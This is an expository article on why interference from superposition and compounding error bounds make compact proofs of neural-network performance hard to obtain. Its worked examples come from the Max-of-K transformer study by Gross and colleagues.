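# Why interference from superposition makes it hard to prove short guarantees about neural networks

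## What is a compact proof of a network's behaviour, and what is interference?

A compact proof is a mathematical guarantee about how well a particular neural network performs, and checking it takes less computation than running the network on every possible input. Researchers who built such proofs by first reverse-engineering small networks found the main algorithm easy to certify. But the weights also contained small leftover terms with no pattern anyone could describe. Because of these terms, the guarantee either took a lot of computation to check or was too weak to be useful.

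Superposition is one possible source of those leftover terms. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and disturb one another, which is called interference.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned during training to make its outputs more accurate. Nobody chooses the algorithm that the trained weights carry out, so people usually measure how good a network is by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the mistakes. Sampling gives a good estimate of average performance, but it can miss a rare kind of input on which the network fails badly, whereas a proof covers every input. Most earlier work that applied formal proof to neural networks aimed at local facts, such as that a small change to a particular picture won't change its label, and used little beyond the network's architecture.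 In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead tried to prove how well a specific trained network performs overall. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from the weights which algorithm a network runs.

Jason Gross, who led that work and had earlier helped to verify the encryption code behind HTTPS, explained his reasons to Daniel Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. The project began with the goal of proving things about networks. Proofs turned out to be very hard to get, and the aim shifted towards using them to measure how well a network has been interpreted. If an automated system produces an explanation of a network, somebody has to grade it, and a proof is hard to fake. A shorter proof with a stronger bound reflects a better understanding of the network.

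### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or, in small experiments, numbers) and turns each one into a vector. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write the update for one block in two steps. The residual stream H first becomes H′ = H + Attn(H), and H′ then becomes H′ + MLP(H′).

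Attn is the attention layer, the only place where information moves between tokens. For each token, the layer scores the tokens visible to it, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and gives the token a mix of their contents in those proportions. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron. It works on each token separately, multiplying by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying by another matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After the last block, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible output, and the highest score is the network's answer.

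Compact proofs often use singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of pieces ranked by strength. Each piece responds to one input direction and produces output along one direction. When the first piece is far stronger than the others, a proof can compute with it alone and treat the rest as an error term.

### A program, an argument and a record

The theorem that Gross and colleagues want has a simple form. Take a network M, a distribution of labelled inputs, and a scoring function f that compares the network's output with the right answer. The theorem is

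average of f(label, M(input)) ≥ b

for some number b. Any score that one can write down formally will do for f. In practice they used accuracy, with every input equally likely.

The proof uses a program C and a mathematical argument Q. C takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q proves that, for *any* network M′ of the given architecture, C(M′) never exceeds the true average score of M′. Running C on the weights of the network at hand gives the bound b. The complete proof is Q together with a record (a "trace") of that run. A reader who doubts the result can read Q once and then check the trace line by line.

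Because Q holds for every set of weights, a mistaken interpretation can worsen the bound but cannot make it false. Suppose a researcher believes that a network finds the largest number in a list by paying attention to it, and designs C around that belief. If the network works in some other way, C will return a poor bound, perhaps 0%, which is still true. Gross told Filan that, in practice, C is ordinary code in a machine-learning library and Q is a pen-and-paper argument, though one could write both in proof-checking software.

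The record accounts for nearly all of the proof's length. Q is a fixed piece of mathematics, so its size doesn't depend on how long C runs. C has to at least read the weights, and even a small network has far more weights than any reasonable Q has symbols. Gross and colleagues therefore use C's running time as the proof's length. They measure how it grows with the size of the network and its inputs, and also how many arithmetic operations C performs on the actual networks.

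A proof's length does not include the time spent finding it. A researcher may study a network for months, or train a second network to help, without making the proof longer. For example, computing a singular value decomposition takes work, but Gross and colleagues count only the work of checking it, which means confirming that the directions are perpendicular and of unit length and that the pieces multiply back to the original matrix.

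Q is an argument about real numbers, but C runs on a computer that rounds. Gross and colleagues write down the two extra error terms needed to close this gap and expect existing tools to be able to bound them, but nobody has yet done so. Their guarantees therefore hold only up to rounding error.

### Length against tightness

Two proofs are always available. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and counts the right answers, which gives an exact bound but makes the proof extremely long. The null proof does no computation and concludes that accuracy is at least 0%. This bound is vacuous because it holds for every network.

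How long brute force takes depends on the number of possible inputs. The networks of Gross and colleagues pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and brute force takes a minute or so. Each additional number multiplies the count by 64. With twenty numbers there are 2¹²⁰ inputs, too many to check by brute force.

Checking only some of the inputs gives proofs between the two extremes and requires no understanding of the network. For example, running a perfectly accurate network on half of the inputs and ignoring the rest proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the compute. The interesting proofs give a better bound than this method for the same compute. Gross and colleagues measure tightness as the bound b divided by the true accuracy, so 1 is a perfect bound and 0 is vacuous.

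To beat the line, a proof has to handle many inputs at once. It sorts the inputs into groups, finds a lower bound on the network's performance over each group that takes little compute, and adds up these bounds, weighted by each group's probability. Grouping can make the overall bound looser. Suppose a network gets exactly one of 1,000 equally likely inputs wrong, so its true accuracy is 99.9%. If the inputs are in ten groups of 100 and C credits a group only when the network gets every input in it right, the group with the mistake scores zero and the bound is 90%. With two groups of 500, the proof is shorter still, but the bound falls to 50%.

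Real proofs lose more than this, because C usually evaluates simplified stand-ins, which Gross and colleagues call relaxed inputs, instead of the actual members of a group. They choose the stand-ins so that the network does at least as well on each real input as on one of its stand-ins, and so that checking a few extreme stand-ins is enough to cover the rest. Knowing the network's algorithm helps in picking groups whose members it processes similarly, and stand-ins that leave out only information the network doesn't use.

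Understanding a network better gives a tighter bound for a given proof length, or a shorter proof of a given bound. Past some point, though, shortening the proof usually loosens the bound. Gross and colleagues compare this to compression. Unless a network is losslessly compressible, shortening its description further loses information, however good the scheme. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) takes the same view and tries to automate the procedure with a crosscoder, a learned dictionary of features that spans several layers. The error terms are still too large to give a non-vacuous bound for a complete small language model.

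### Pessimal ablation

An interpretation never accounts for every number in a network. The leftover terms that nobody can describe briefly are called structureless noise, whether they are actually random or have a structure nobody has found. Interpretability researchers normally handle these terms by ablation, which means replacing a part of the network with something uninformative and measuring how much performance drops. Comparing a proof with ablation is the easiest way to see how the proof handles them.

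Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the usual ways to ablate part of a network. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zero, mean ablation with its average over the inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input drawn at random. None of these replacements carries information about the current input. If performance barely drops, the researcher concludes that the part did not matter much.

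Performance can also drop because the replacement value misleads later layers, apart from any effect of the missing information. Li and Janson call this spoofing. To remove it, they propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. Most of the damage from the ordinary methods therefore came from the replacement value, not from losing the component's information.

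A proof uses pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of the network to whatever values hurt performance most, among all the values the proof has not ruled out. These values may differ from one input to the next. The result is a guarantee because the true values are among those still allowed, so the real network can do no worse than the ablated one. Zero, mean and resample ablation give no such guarantee, since the true values might hurt performance more on some input than the replacements did.

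Suppose, using invented numbers, that the part of the network that researchers understand scores the right answer 5 points above its closest rival. Suppose also that the leftover part changes that lead by at most 1 point in either direction on any real input, and by zero on average.

| Treatment of the leftover part | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 5 |
| Mean ablation | 5 |
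| Resample ablation | between 4 and 6 |
| Pessimal, if the proof can show the shift is at most 1 | at least 4 |
| Pessimal, if the proof can only show the shift is at most 8 | at least −3 |

In the last row, C has to count the input as a failure, even though the network gets it right, because the quickest available bound on the leftover part is eight times too loose. A tighter bound would need a longer computation. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with their small transformers when they tried to make their proofs as short as possible.

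### Superposition and interference

Some of these leftover terms may be accidents that training never removed. Of the possible explanations for them, interference has the best-developed theory.

The theory treats a feature as a direction. If a layer represents "this text is in French" by the direction w₁ and "this text mentions a dog" by w₂, then a text with both properties produces the vector f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the features' strengths. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction. When the directions are perpendicular, each reading depends only on the strength of its own feature. But a space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, and a network might benefit from representing many more features than that.

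Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split a reading into its ingredients. For directions of length one, and with no other noise in the layer, the reading of feature i is

fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, with the sum over every other feature j.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference. Each entry in the sum is the overlap between two directions times the strength of the interfering feature. Shi and colleagues use "superposition" only when the directions overlap and some decoder can still recover the features to a stated accuracy. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is not enough, because rotating a clean set of perpendicular directions by 45 degrees produces such neurons without losing any information.

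Networks can tolerate interference because most features are off most of the time. Shi and colleagues analyse the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. If each is on independently with probability p, a ReLU readout fails only when both are on, because they cancel, and the total expected squared error is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and dropping the other gives an error of p. At p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

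Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration that trained networks do this, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were always on, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was off 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

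The case of three features in two dimensions is small enough to do by hand. For three equally important and equally rare features the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Any two of these vectors have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature's reading is its own strength minus half the sum of the other two strengths. No other arrangement would make the largest dot product smaller in absolute value, because the Welch bound implies that among any three unit vectors in a plane, some pair has a dot product of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

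| Features on (strength 1) | Stored vector | Raw readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, the other two have a readout of −0.5 and the ReLU sets both to zero, so recovery is perfect. With two on, the correct features come out at half strength. With all three on, the directions cancel exactly, so the stored vector is the same as for an empty input and no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

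A proof about this network might give a lower bound on how often it recovers all three features exactly. If the proof contains nothing about which features occur together, pessimal ablation sets all three to 1 on every input and the bound is 0%. If the features exclude one another, because they stand for three different words that might occupy the same position, one line of argument rules out the bottom two rows of the table and the bound is 100%. If the features are independent and each is on 5% of the time, at most one is on in 99.275% of inputs, and that is the bound. The weights are identical in all three cases, so the bounds differ only because the proofs use different information about which features occur together.

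In the toy model, the experimenter chooses how often features occur together, so that frequency needs no proof. In a trained transformer, earlier layers compute the features in a middle layer, so the claim that three of them rarely fire together is a claim about those earlier layers and needs its own proof. Training often limits interference. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tended to place features that never occur together in opposite directions, where they interfere little with each other. But a proof has to check that a network has this arrangement.

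Suppose a layer has 1,000 features, each with strength between 0 and 1, and no two of their directions overlap by more than 0.05. If the proof can establish that at most five features are ever on together, interference shifts any reading by at most 0.25, so a signal of 1 stands out clearly. Otherwise, the proof has to cover the case where all the other features are on at once, and the bound rises to 999 × 0.05, or about 50. Checking every possible set of five features one at a time would mean more than eight trillion cases.

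## What happened when researchers tried to shorten proofs about a small transformer?

The interference examples above were toy cases with a handful of features. Gross and colleagues studied networks that had gone through ordinary training on a task they call Max-of-K, which is to pick the largest of K whole numbers. They chose the simplest task and the simplest transformer they could.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained 151 networks of the same design from different random starting points. Each input was a sequence of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each network was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. Accuracy over all possible sequences averaged 0.9992. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on every network.

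### The algorithm inside the networks

Each network has one layer with one attention head, no MLP, and 32-dimensional vectors. It gives its answer at the last position, so the only attention scores that matter are those between the last number and each of the four numbers in the input.

With only one layer, the weights multiply out into a few tables. Let E be the matrix that turns each number into a vector, and U the matrix that turns the final vector into 64 output scores. The head has four 32 × 32 matrices called Q, K, V and O (this K has nothing to do with the K in the task's name). Nearly everything the network does is in three tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns:

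- The attention table, E·Q·Kᵀ·Eᵀ, holds the score that each possible last number gives to each number in the sequence.
- The copying table, E·V·O·U, holds how much attending to a number raises each output.
- The direct table, E·U, holds how much the last number raises each output without going through the head.

Two much smaller tables hold the effects of position. The paper labels the three main tables EQKE, EVOU and EU.

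The attention table consists almost entirely of one pattern. Its largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the next about 13, a ratio of roughly 620. In the dominant pattern, the score barely depends on the last number in the sequence and rises steadily with the number being scored. After the usual scaling, each increase of 1 in that number adds about 1.24 to its score, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 40, 5, 37, the number 40 gets about 98% of the attention, 37 gets most of the rest, and the other two get practically none.

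The copying table's large values are on the diagonal, so attending to a number raises that number's output about 22 points above the average of the others. This pattern fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but only around 0.01% of sequences have a maximum that small. The other tables contribute little. A typical entry in the direct table is about 2.5. When the researchers set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

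The networks attend to the largest number and copy it. This one-sentence interpretation holds for all 151 networks, and the proofs show how much of their accuracy follows from it.

### From four numbers to three

Brute force, which uses no interpretation at all, costs about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations (140 trillion) by the researchers' estimate.

Gross told Filan that he found the shorter proofs by fixing a length first. For example, he would let the length grow with the cube of the vocabulary size, then ask which distinctions between inputs he could make within that limit. A cubic limit lets a program go through every combination of three numbers. He chose the largest number m, the last number q, and one other number t.

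Four-number sequences reduce to these triples because of the way attention adds up. Fix m, q and some wrong output r. Let the head give number t the weight e^a(t) before normalising, and let d(t) be how far attending to t pushes r ahead of m, with the direct path's push included. Leaving position aside, the network prefers m to r exactly when

Σ e^a(tᵢ) · d(tᵢ) < 0, summed over the four positions.

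Each position adds a term to the sum that doesn't depend on what the other positions contain. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, for example, m is 50, q is 30, and 12 and 7 fill the free positions. The sum for this sequence is the average of the sum with 12 in both free positions and the sum with 7 in both, so it is negative if those two are. The program therefore only has to test sequences in which a single number fills both free positions. If 48 of the 50 numbers below m pass that test, the program counts the network as correct on 3 × 48² = 6,912 of the 7,500 sequences of this shape.

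The proof has to track how much attention each number can receive. A much easier argument would assume that all the attention falls on the worst number, since an attention head outputs a weighted average, which is never worse than its worst member. But Gross and colleagues point out that this gives an accuracy bound of 0%, because a network that puts no attention on the largest number gets the answer wrong.

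The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and gives an average bound of 0.953. It still guarantees most of the network's accuracy with about four million times fewer operations. The proof does not treat position exactly. For each triple, the program assumes the least favourable ordering and adds the largest positional contribution towards a wrong answer, as if all the attention fell on the worst position.

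The advantage over brute force grows with longer sequences. The researchers trained another 604 networks on larger versions of the task and reused the same proofs. The cubic proof gave bounds of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes each. Brute force for twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which they estimated to be 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

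### From three numbers to two

To run in less than cubic time, the program can no longer check m, q and t together, only in pairs. A wrong number t does harm both by drawing attention away from m and through what the head copies from it, which favours a wrong output. In quadratic time, the program has to search separately for the number that draws the most attention and the number that does the most damage when copied. It then has to allow for a single number with both faults, even though the two may be different and no such number may exist.

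The interpretation helps here because attention falls off so quickly that only numbers close to m can do much harm. In the network the researchers examined most closely, attending fully to a wrong number would typically favour the worst output by about 43 points, while the copying table normally puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. A number just below m gets about a third of m's weight and can still do about 13 points of damage. The damage falls to 1.1 points for a number three steps below m and 0.3 points for one four steps below.

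For each m, q and count of smaller numbers, the program uses a gap and certifies only the sequences in which every smaller number is at least that far below m. It counts the rest as failures. The gaps are mostly between 1 and 5, and using them excludes about 6.9% of sequences in that network. Finding the right gaps by the obvious method takes longer than brute force, but the proof only has to list them and check that they work.

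The resulting sub-cubic proof takes about 2²¹ (2 million) operations and gives a bound of 0.702. Without what Gross and colleagues call the mean+diff trick, the bound would be 0.349.

The trick applies to sums whose terms share a variable. Suppose a program needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but has time to loop over only two variables at a time. The obvious method is to minimise f and g separately and add the results. Suppose f is k(y) plus or minus 0.1 and g is −k(y) plus or minus 0.1, where k ranges from 0 to 10. The true minimum is −0.2, because k cancels. The separate minima are −0.1 and −10.1, which add up to −10.2, because f and g reach their minima at different values of y. The trick moves the average of f over x into g. If the errors in f average to zero, k cancels when the program minimises this new sum, and adding the minimum of the remainder of f gives −0.2.

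In the Max-of-4 networks, the direct path behaves like f, favouring larger outputs by nearly the same amount whichever number comes last. The program averages the direct table over the last number, combines that average with the other terms for each output, and takes the worst case only over the small remainder. This doubles the bound with no visible change in the number of operations.

### Proofs that never build the tables

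The sub-cubic proof still multiplies the weight matrices together to get the three 64 × 64 tables. With a vocabulary of size v and vectors of width d, this takes on the order of v²d operations, far more than reading the weights once. Since the attention table is almost a single pattern, a program should be able to avoid building it, provided it can bound the leftover part with little computation.

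Softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row, so the relevant size of the leftover part is the largest difference between two entries in one row. The researchers bound this with what they call the max row-diff trick. For a product of two matrices A and B, the largest difference within any row of AB is at most

the maximum over rows r of Σₖ |A(r, k)| · (largest minus smallest entry in row k of B).

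The program finds the spread of each row of B once and reuses it for every row of A, which takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices. But the formula ignores the signs of A's entries. If a row of A is (1, −1) and both rows of B are (3, 0), the product is (0, 0), which has no spread, but the formula gives 3 + 3 = 6.

The 100 sub-cubic strategies combine ten ways of bounding the leftover attention scores, five ways of handling the direct path, and the choice of whether to use mean+diff. The table gives the main strategies, with averages over the 151 networks. Here k is the number of positions, which is 4.

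| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Bound | Bound without the trick | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 0.349 (mean+diff) | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 | 0.284 (row-diff) | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 0.000003 (row-diff) | 2¹³ |
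| Low-rank both | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 0.000003 (row-diff) | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic attention | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.316 | | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.283 | | 2¹³ |

The low-rank proofs for attention multiply some of the matrices together but never build the full table. For the leftover part, the quadratic versions avoid these multiplications by applying the row-diff formula repeatedly along the chain of matrices, so the computation in this step is proportional to the number of weights.

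Without the row-diff trick, a program can bound the leftover by its largest singular value. For the direct path, this bound is so loose that the program can prove the model correct on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Those are probably just sequences in which all four numbers are the same, since the program can check these without using the error bound.

The v²d term appears in every row below the cubic proof because nobody found a way to avoid building the copying table. Gross and colleagues say that the row-diff trick doesn't obviously apply there, which they connect to not understanding how the table's matrices produce copying. As a result, the operation counts barely fall below 2²¹. On networks this small, going from the sub-cubic proof to the quadratic ones lowers the bound from 0.70 to about 0.3 and saves very few operations. The result is similar when the vocabulary is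 doubled to 128 and the sequence has ten numbers. The sub-cubic and quadratic proofs all take about 2²⁴ operations there, but the bound is 0.622 for the sub-cubic proof and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the quadratic ones. In a larger network, the quadratic proofs would slow the growth in operations for the attention and direct parts, but the experiment shows that this slower growth comes only with a much looser bound.

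Even so, all these proofs do far better than checking a sample of inputs. By the same estimates, brute force with 2²¹ operations would check less than a ten-millionth of the sequences.

### Do shorter proofs contain more understanding?

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is the researchers' attempt to measure how much understanding a proof uses. Any proof treats some parts of a network as black boxes and looks up their values, and the unexplained dimensionality is the total number of values looked up. A lower number means that the interpretation accounts for more of the network. Brute force treats the whole network as one black box that maps each of 64⁴ sequences to 64 scores, which makes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof looks up the three large tables and the two positional ones, for a total of 12,800 entries, or roughly 2¹⁴.

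Across the 102 strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. The researchers call this correlation suggestive, which seems right, since most of it comes from the large drops from brute force to the cubic proof and from the cubic proof to the rest. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, proof length and the number of unexplained dimensions each vary by only a factor of about two, and the low-rank attention proof has fewer unexplained dimensions than the sub-cubic proof but is slightly longer.

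The evidence that a more accurate interpretation gives a tighter bound is more direct, because it compares different networks using the same proof strategy. Several strategies rely on the attention table being a single pattern, which is truer of some networks than of others. Gross and colleagues measured how close each network comes to this by the ratio of the first two singular values, and compared that ratio with the bound as a fraction of true accuracy. In the plain version of the proof, which bounds the leftover by its largest singular value, a ratio higher by 100 goes with a bound about two percentage points higher. The ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation between networks (R² = 0.41). For larger versions of the task, R² is between 0.22 and 0.42. The trend is less clear for the other strategies.

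Across all strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more of the interpretation have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or flips in the combined data. Shorter proofs use more of the interpretation, but they also leave out more of the network. So a loose bound alone doesn't show that an interpretation is poor, and judging an interpretation by its bounds requires comparing proofs of similar length.

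Other researchers have stated the result more strongly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging interpretations of networks, credits the Max-of-K work with showing that faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs. The Max-of-K study's evidence for tighter bounds is a moderate correlation on one task, and its evidence for efficiency is that every short proof with a useful bound depended on the interpretation.

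The researchers also learned about the networks from the proofs, though they didn't consider this a new kind of insight. Replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly affects the bound, so the direct path can't depend much on the last number. Similarly, if subtracting the average over last numbers improves the bound on the direct path for a given network, its number vectors must share a component that the output matrix fails to filter out.

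### How an error of 1.85 became 97

The sharpest drop in the table, from 0.61 to 0.28, comes from changing how the program bounds the leftover part of the attention scores. Gross and colleagues traced this step in detail for one network.

The attention table is a product of four matrices, E, Q, Kᵀ and Eᵀ. (The two copies of E differ slightly because each includes some positional information.) The researchers split each matrix into its strongest rank-one pieces and a remainder, taking two pieces from each E and one each from Q and K. Multiplying out gives 36 terms. In 35 of them, at least one factor is a strong piece, so the term has rank one and the program can compute it exactly with little computation. The last term, the product of the four remainders, is the error that the proof has to bound.

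The product of the four remainders adds only a small error. The largest difference within any row was 1.85, and the average over all 151 networks was 1.99. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 each time a number increases by one, so the error shifts the comparison between two numbers by at most about a quarter of that. Because the numbers are whole, this can hardly ever change which one gets the most attention.

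But calculating the 1.85 figure requires the multiplication that the proof was meant to avoid. The next table lists ways to bound the same error with less computation, and its last column divides each bound by the 6.9 points that one step is worth in this network.

| How the program bounds the error | Largest difference within a row | Equivalent in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and read it off | 1.85 | 0.3 |
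| Multiply them into two matrices, then apply the row-diff formula | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
| Apply the row-diff formula along the whole chain | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four remainders | 2,732 | about 400 |

*Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, gives a shorter version of this list under the title "Compounding errors from lack of structure". It adds that doubling the largest entry of the finished error matrix gives about 2.0, nearly the exact answer. Almost any rough method works once the program has computed that matrix, but the errors compound when it has to bound the four remainders one at a time and combine the results.

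The fourth row of the table shows how this happens. The largest singular values of the four remainders are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, and a factor of √2 converts it into a bound of 43 on the difference between two entries. The largest singular value of the actual product is only 7.6. The direction in which one remainder stretches vectors most is evidently not the direction in which the next one does, so the actual product is smaller than the separate figures allow. A program that uses only the four separate figures has to assume that the directions line up.

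A bound of 14 steps explains most of the lost accuracy. If the error could be as large as 14 steps, the program can prove that the network attends most to the largest number only for sequences where every smaller number is at least 14 below it. About 40% of sequences satisfy this, and the quadratic attention proof, which has other losses too, certifies 31.6% on average. In the network that the researchers traced, replacing the 5.67 bound with the 97 bound and changing nothing else cut the proved accuracy from 0.635 to 0.293.

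The bound in the last row is useless, since no two numbers between 0 and 63 are 400 steps apart, and the researchers call it unusably large. In the main text they say that bounding the errors separately leads to a trivial bound on performance. That is true of the crudest method, but the row-diff chain, though about fifty times too loose, still proves that the average network gets more than a quarter of sequences right. These networks have one layer of attention with four matrices in a row, which is about as short a chain as a transformer can have.

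The researchers do know that the remainders are uniformly small. Once the strongest pieces are removed, no direction in the network's 32-dimensional space separates any two numbers by much. The entries of the four remainder matrices look like draws from a normal distribution, although random numbers of the same size would give a slightly smaller error. But the researchers have no explanation, shorter than the multiplication itself, for why the product of four small remainders should also be small. They suspect that for many networks no short explanation exists that a person could understand, and that compounding errors may therefore be a practical obstacle beyond this task. The experiment can't settle this, because it shows only that several standard inequalities fail to give a tight bound with little computation, and a cleverer one might do better.

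The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the project, draws a more pessimistic conclusion. It argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with how the network gets its answers. Each interaction leaves an error term that needs a worst-case bound. Ruling these interactions out means proving that some structure is absent, which mathematicians often cannot do even when nobody doubts the answer. For example, no one has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed. ARC therefore considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. The Max-of-K results are consistent with this view, but they come from single-layer networks, where it is still feasible to multiply the matrices and get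 the exact error.

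## Why is the worst-case bound on noise so much larger than the noise itself?

In the Max-of-4 networks, the quickest bound on the leftover attention scores was about fifty times larger than the error that Gross and colleagues measured. Gaps like this appear whenever a proof uses only the size of each error and not its sign or direction. Errors with unrelated signs mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the same direction unless it rules this out.

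### Adding up many small errors

Suppose an output contains 10,000 error terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. The triangle inequality says that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms, so the total error is at most 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. It reaches that size only if all the terms have the same sign.

Suppose we add 10,000 errors of size 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. The total averages zero, and its variance is the sum of the separate variances, 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so its typical size is √1 = 1. The chance that it exceeds 10 in either direction is below 10⁻²¹, but the triangle inequality only guarantees that it is at most 100. In general, n errors of size e have a typical total of e√n, while the triangle inequality gives a bound of en, which is √n times larger.

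But that probability is over the coin flips, and a trained network's weights are fixed. A proof could try to use the variance calculation by averaging over inputs instead. The variances add up if the errors are uncorrelated, but showing this directly for 10,000 terms means checking about 50 million pairs. The row-diff formula in the Max-of-4 proofs avoids these checks by ignoring signs, so at every matrix multiplication it adds up the sizes of the errors as if none of them cancelled.

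### Passing errors through layers

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that, for any two inputs, the distance between the outputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. For multiplication by a matrix, L is the largest singular value, and for ReLU it is 1. When one layer feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the pair is at most the product of their constants. A proof that uses only the layers' separate constants must therefore multiply its error bound by each one. With a constant of 2 in each of 10 layers, the bound grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a bound of 0.001 on the initial error becomes about 1, as large as a signal of strength 1.

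A Lipschitz constant of 2 is modest for a transformer block. The block adds its output to the residual stream, so even if the added part has a constant of 1, the whole step can double an error.

Random matrices show how loose a layer-by-layer bound can be. If a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is filled with independent normal random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1/1,000, its largest singular value is close to 2, but it barely changes the length of a typical vector. For ten such matrices, multiplying the largest singular values gives a bound of about 1,024 on how much an error can grow. A typical error stays about its original size, and even the worst error grows only about 5.3 times, because the directions of greatest stretch don't line up, as with the Max-of-4 remainders. The bound is therefore nearly 200 times too large even for the worst direction.

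Finding the figure of 5.3 for particular matrices means working with their product. A network with ReLUs between the layers has no single product to compute, because different inputs turn on different neurons. Gross told Filan that earlier proofs about networks relied on interval propagation and case analysis. Interval propagation carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time, so the ranges tend to widen in the same way.

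### 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions

Both effects apply to errors in general. For interference, we can calculate the sizes from the number of features and dimensions. Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions has 100,000 feature directions of length one, chosen at random, and that 100 features are active at strength 1 while the rest are off.

In a 1,000-dimensional space, the squared overlaps between one direction and 1,000 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/1,000. A random direction is no more likely to align with one axis than another, so the typical overlap between two random directions is √(1/1,000) ≈ 0.032.

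The reading of an inactive feature is the sum of its overlaps with the 100 active ones. Their signs are random, so the typical sum is √100 × 0.032 ≈ 0.32. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions.

**Largest overlap.** There are 100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 × 10⁹ pairs. The overlaps are close to normally distributed, and the largest of n normal draws is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from zero. Here ln n is about 22.3, so the largest overlap is about 6.7 × 0.032 ≈ 0.21. (This estimate is a few per cent too high.)

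If a proof shows only that no overlap exceeds 0.21 and that 100 features are active, it has to allow for noise as large as 100 × 0.21 = 21.

The bound is about 67 times the typical interference. Ignoring the signs makes it √100 = 10 times larger, and treating every overlap as if it were the largest makes it another 6.7 times larger. But typical interference is only one of the quantities a proof might need.

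| Quantity | Interference |
|---|---|
| One inactive feature, random set of 100 active | 0.3 |
| The most disturbed of all the inactive features, random set of 100 active | 1.4 |
| One inactive feature, worst possible set of 100 active | 11 |
| Bound from the largest overlap alone | 21 |

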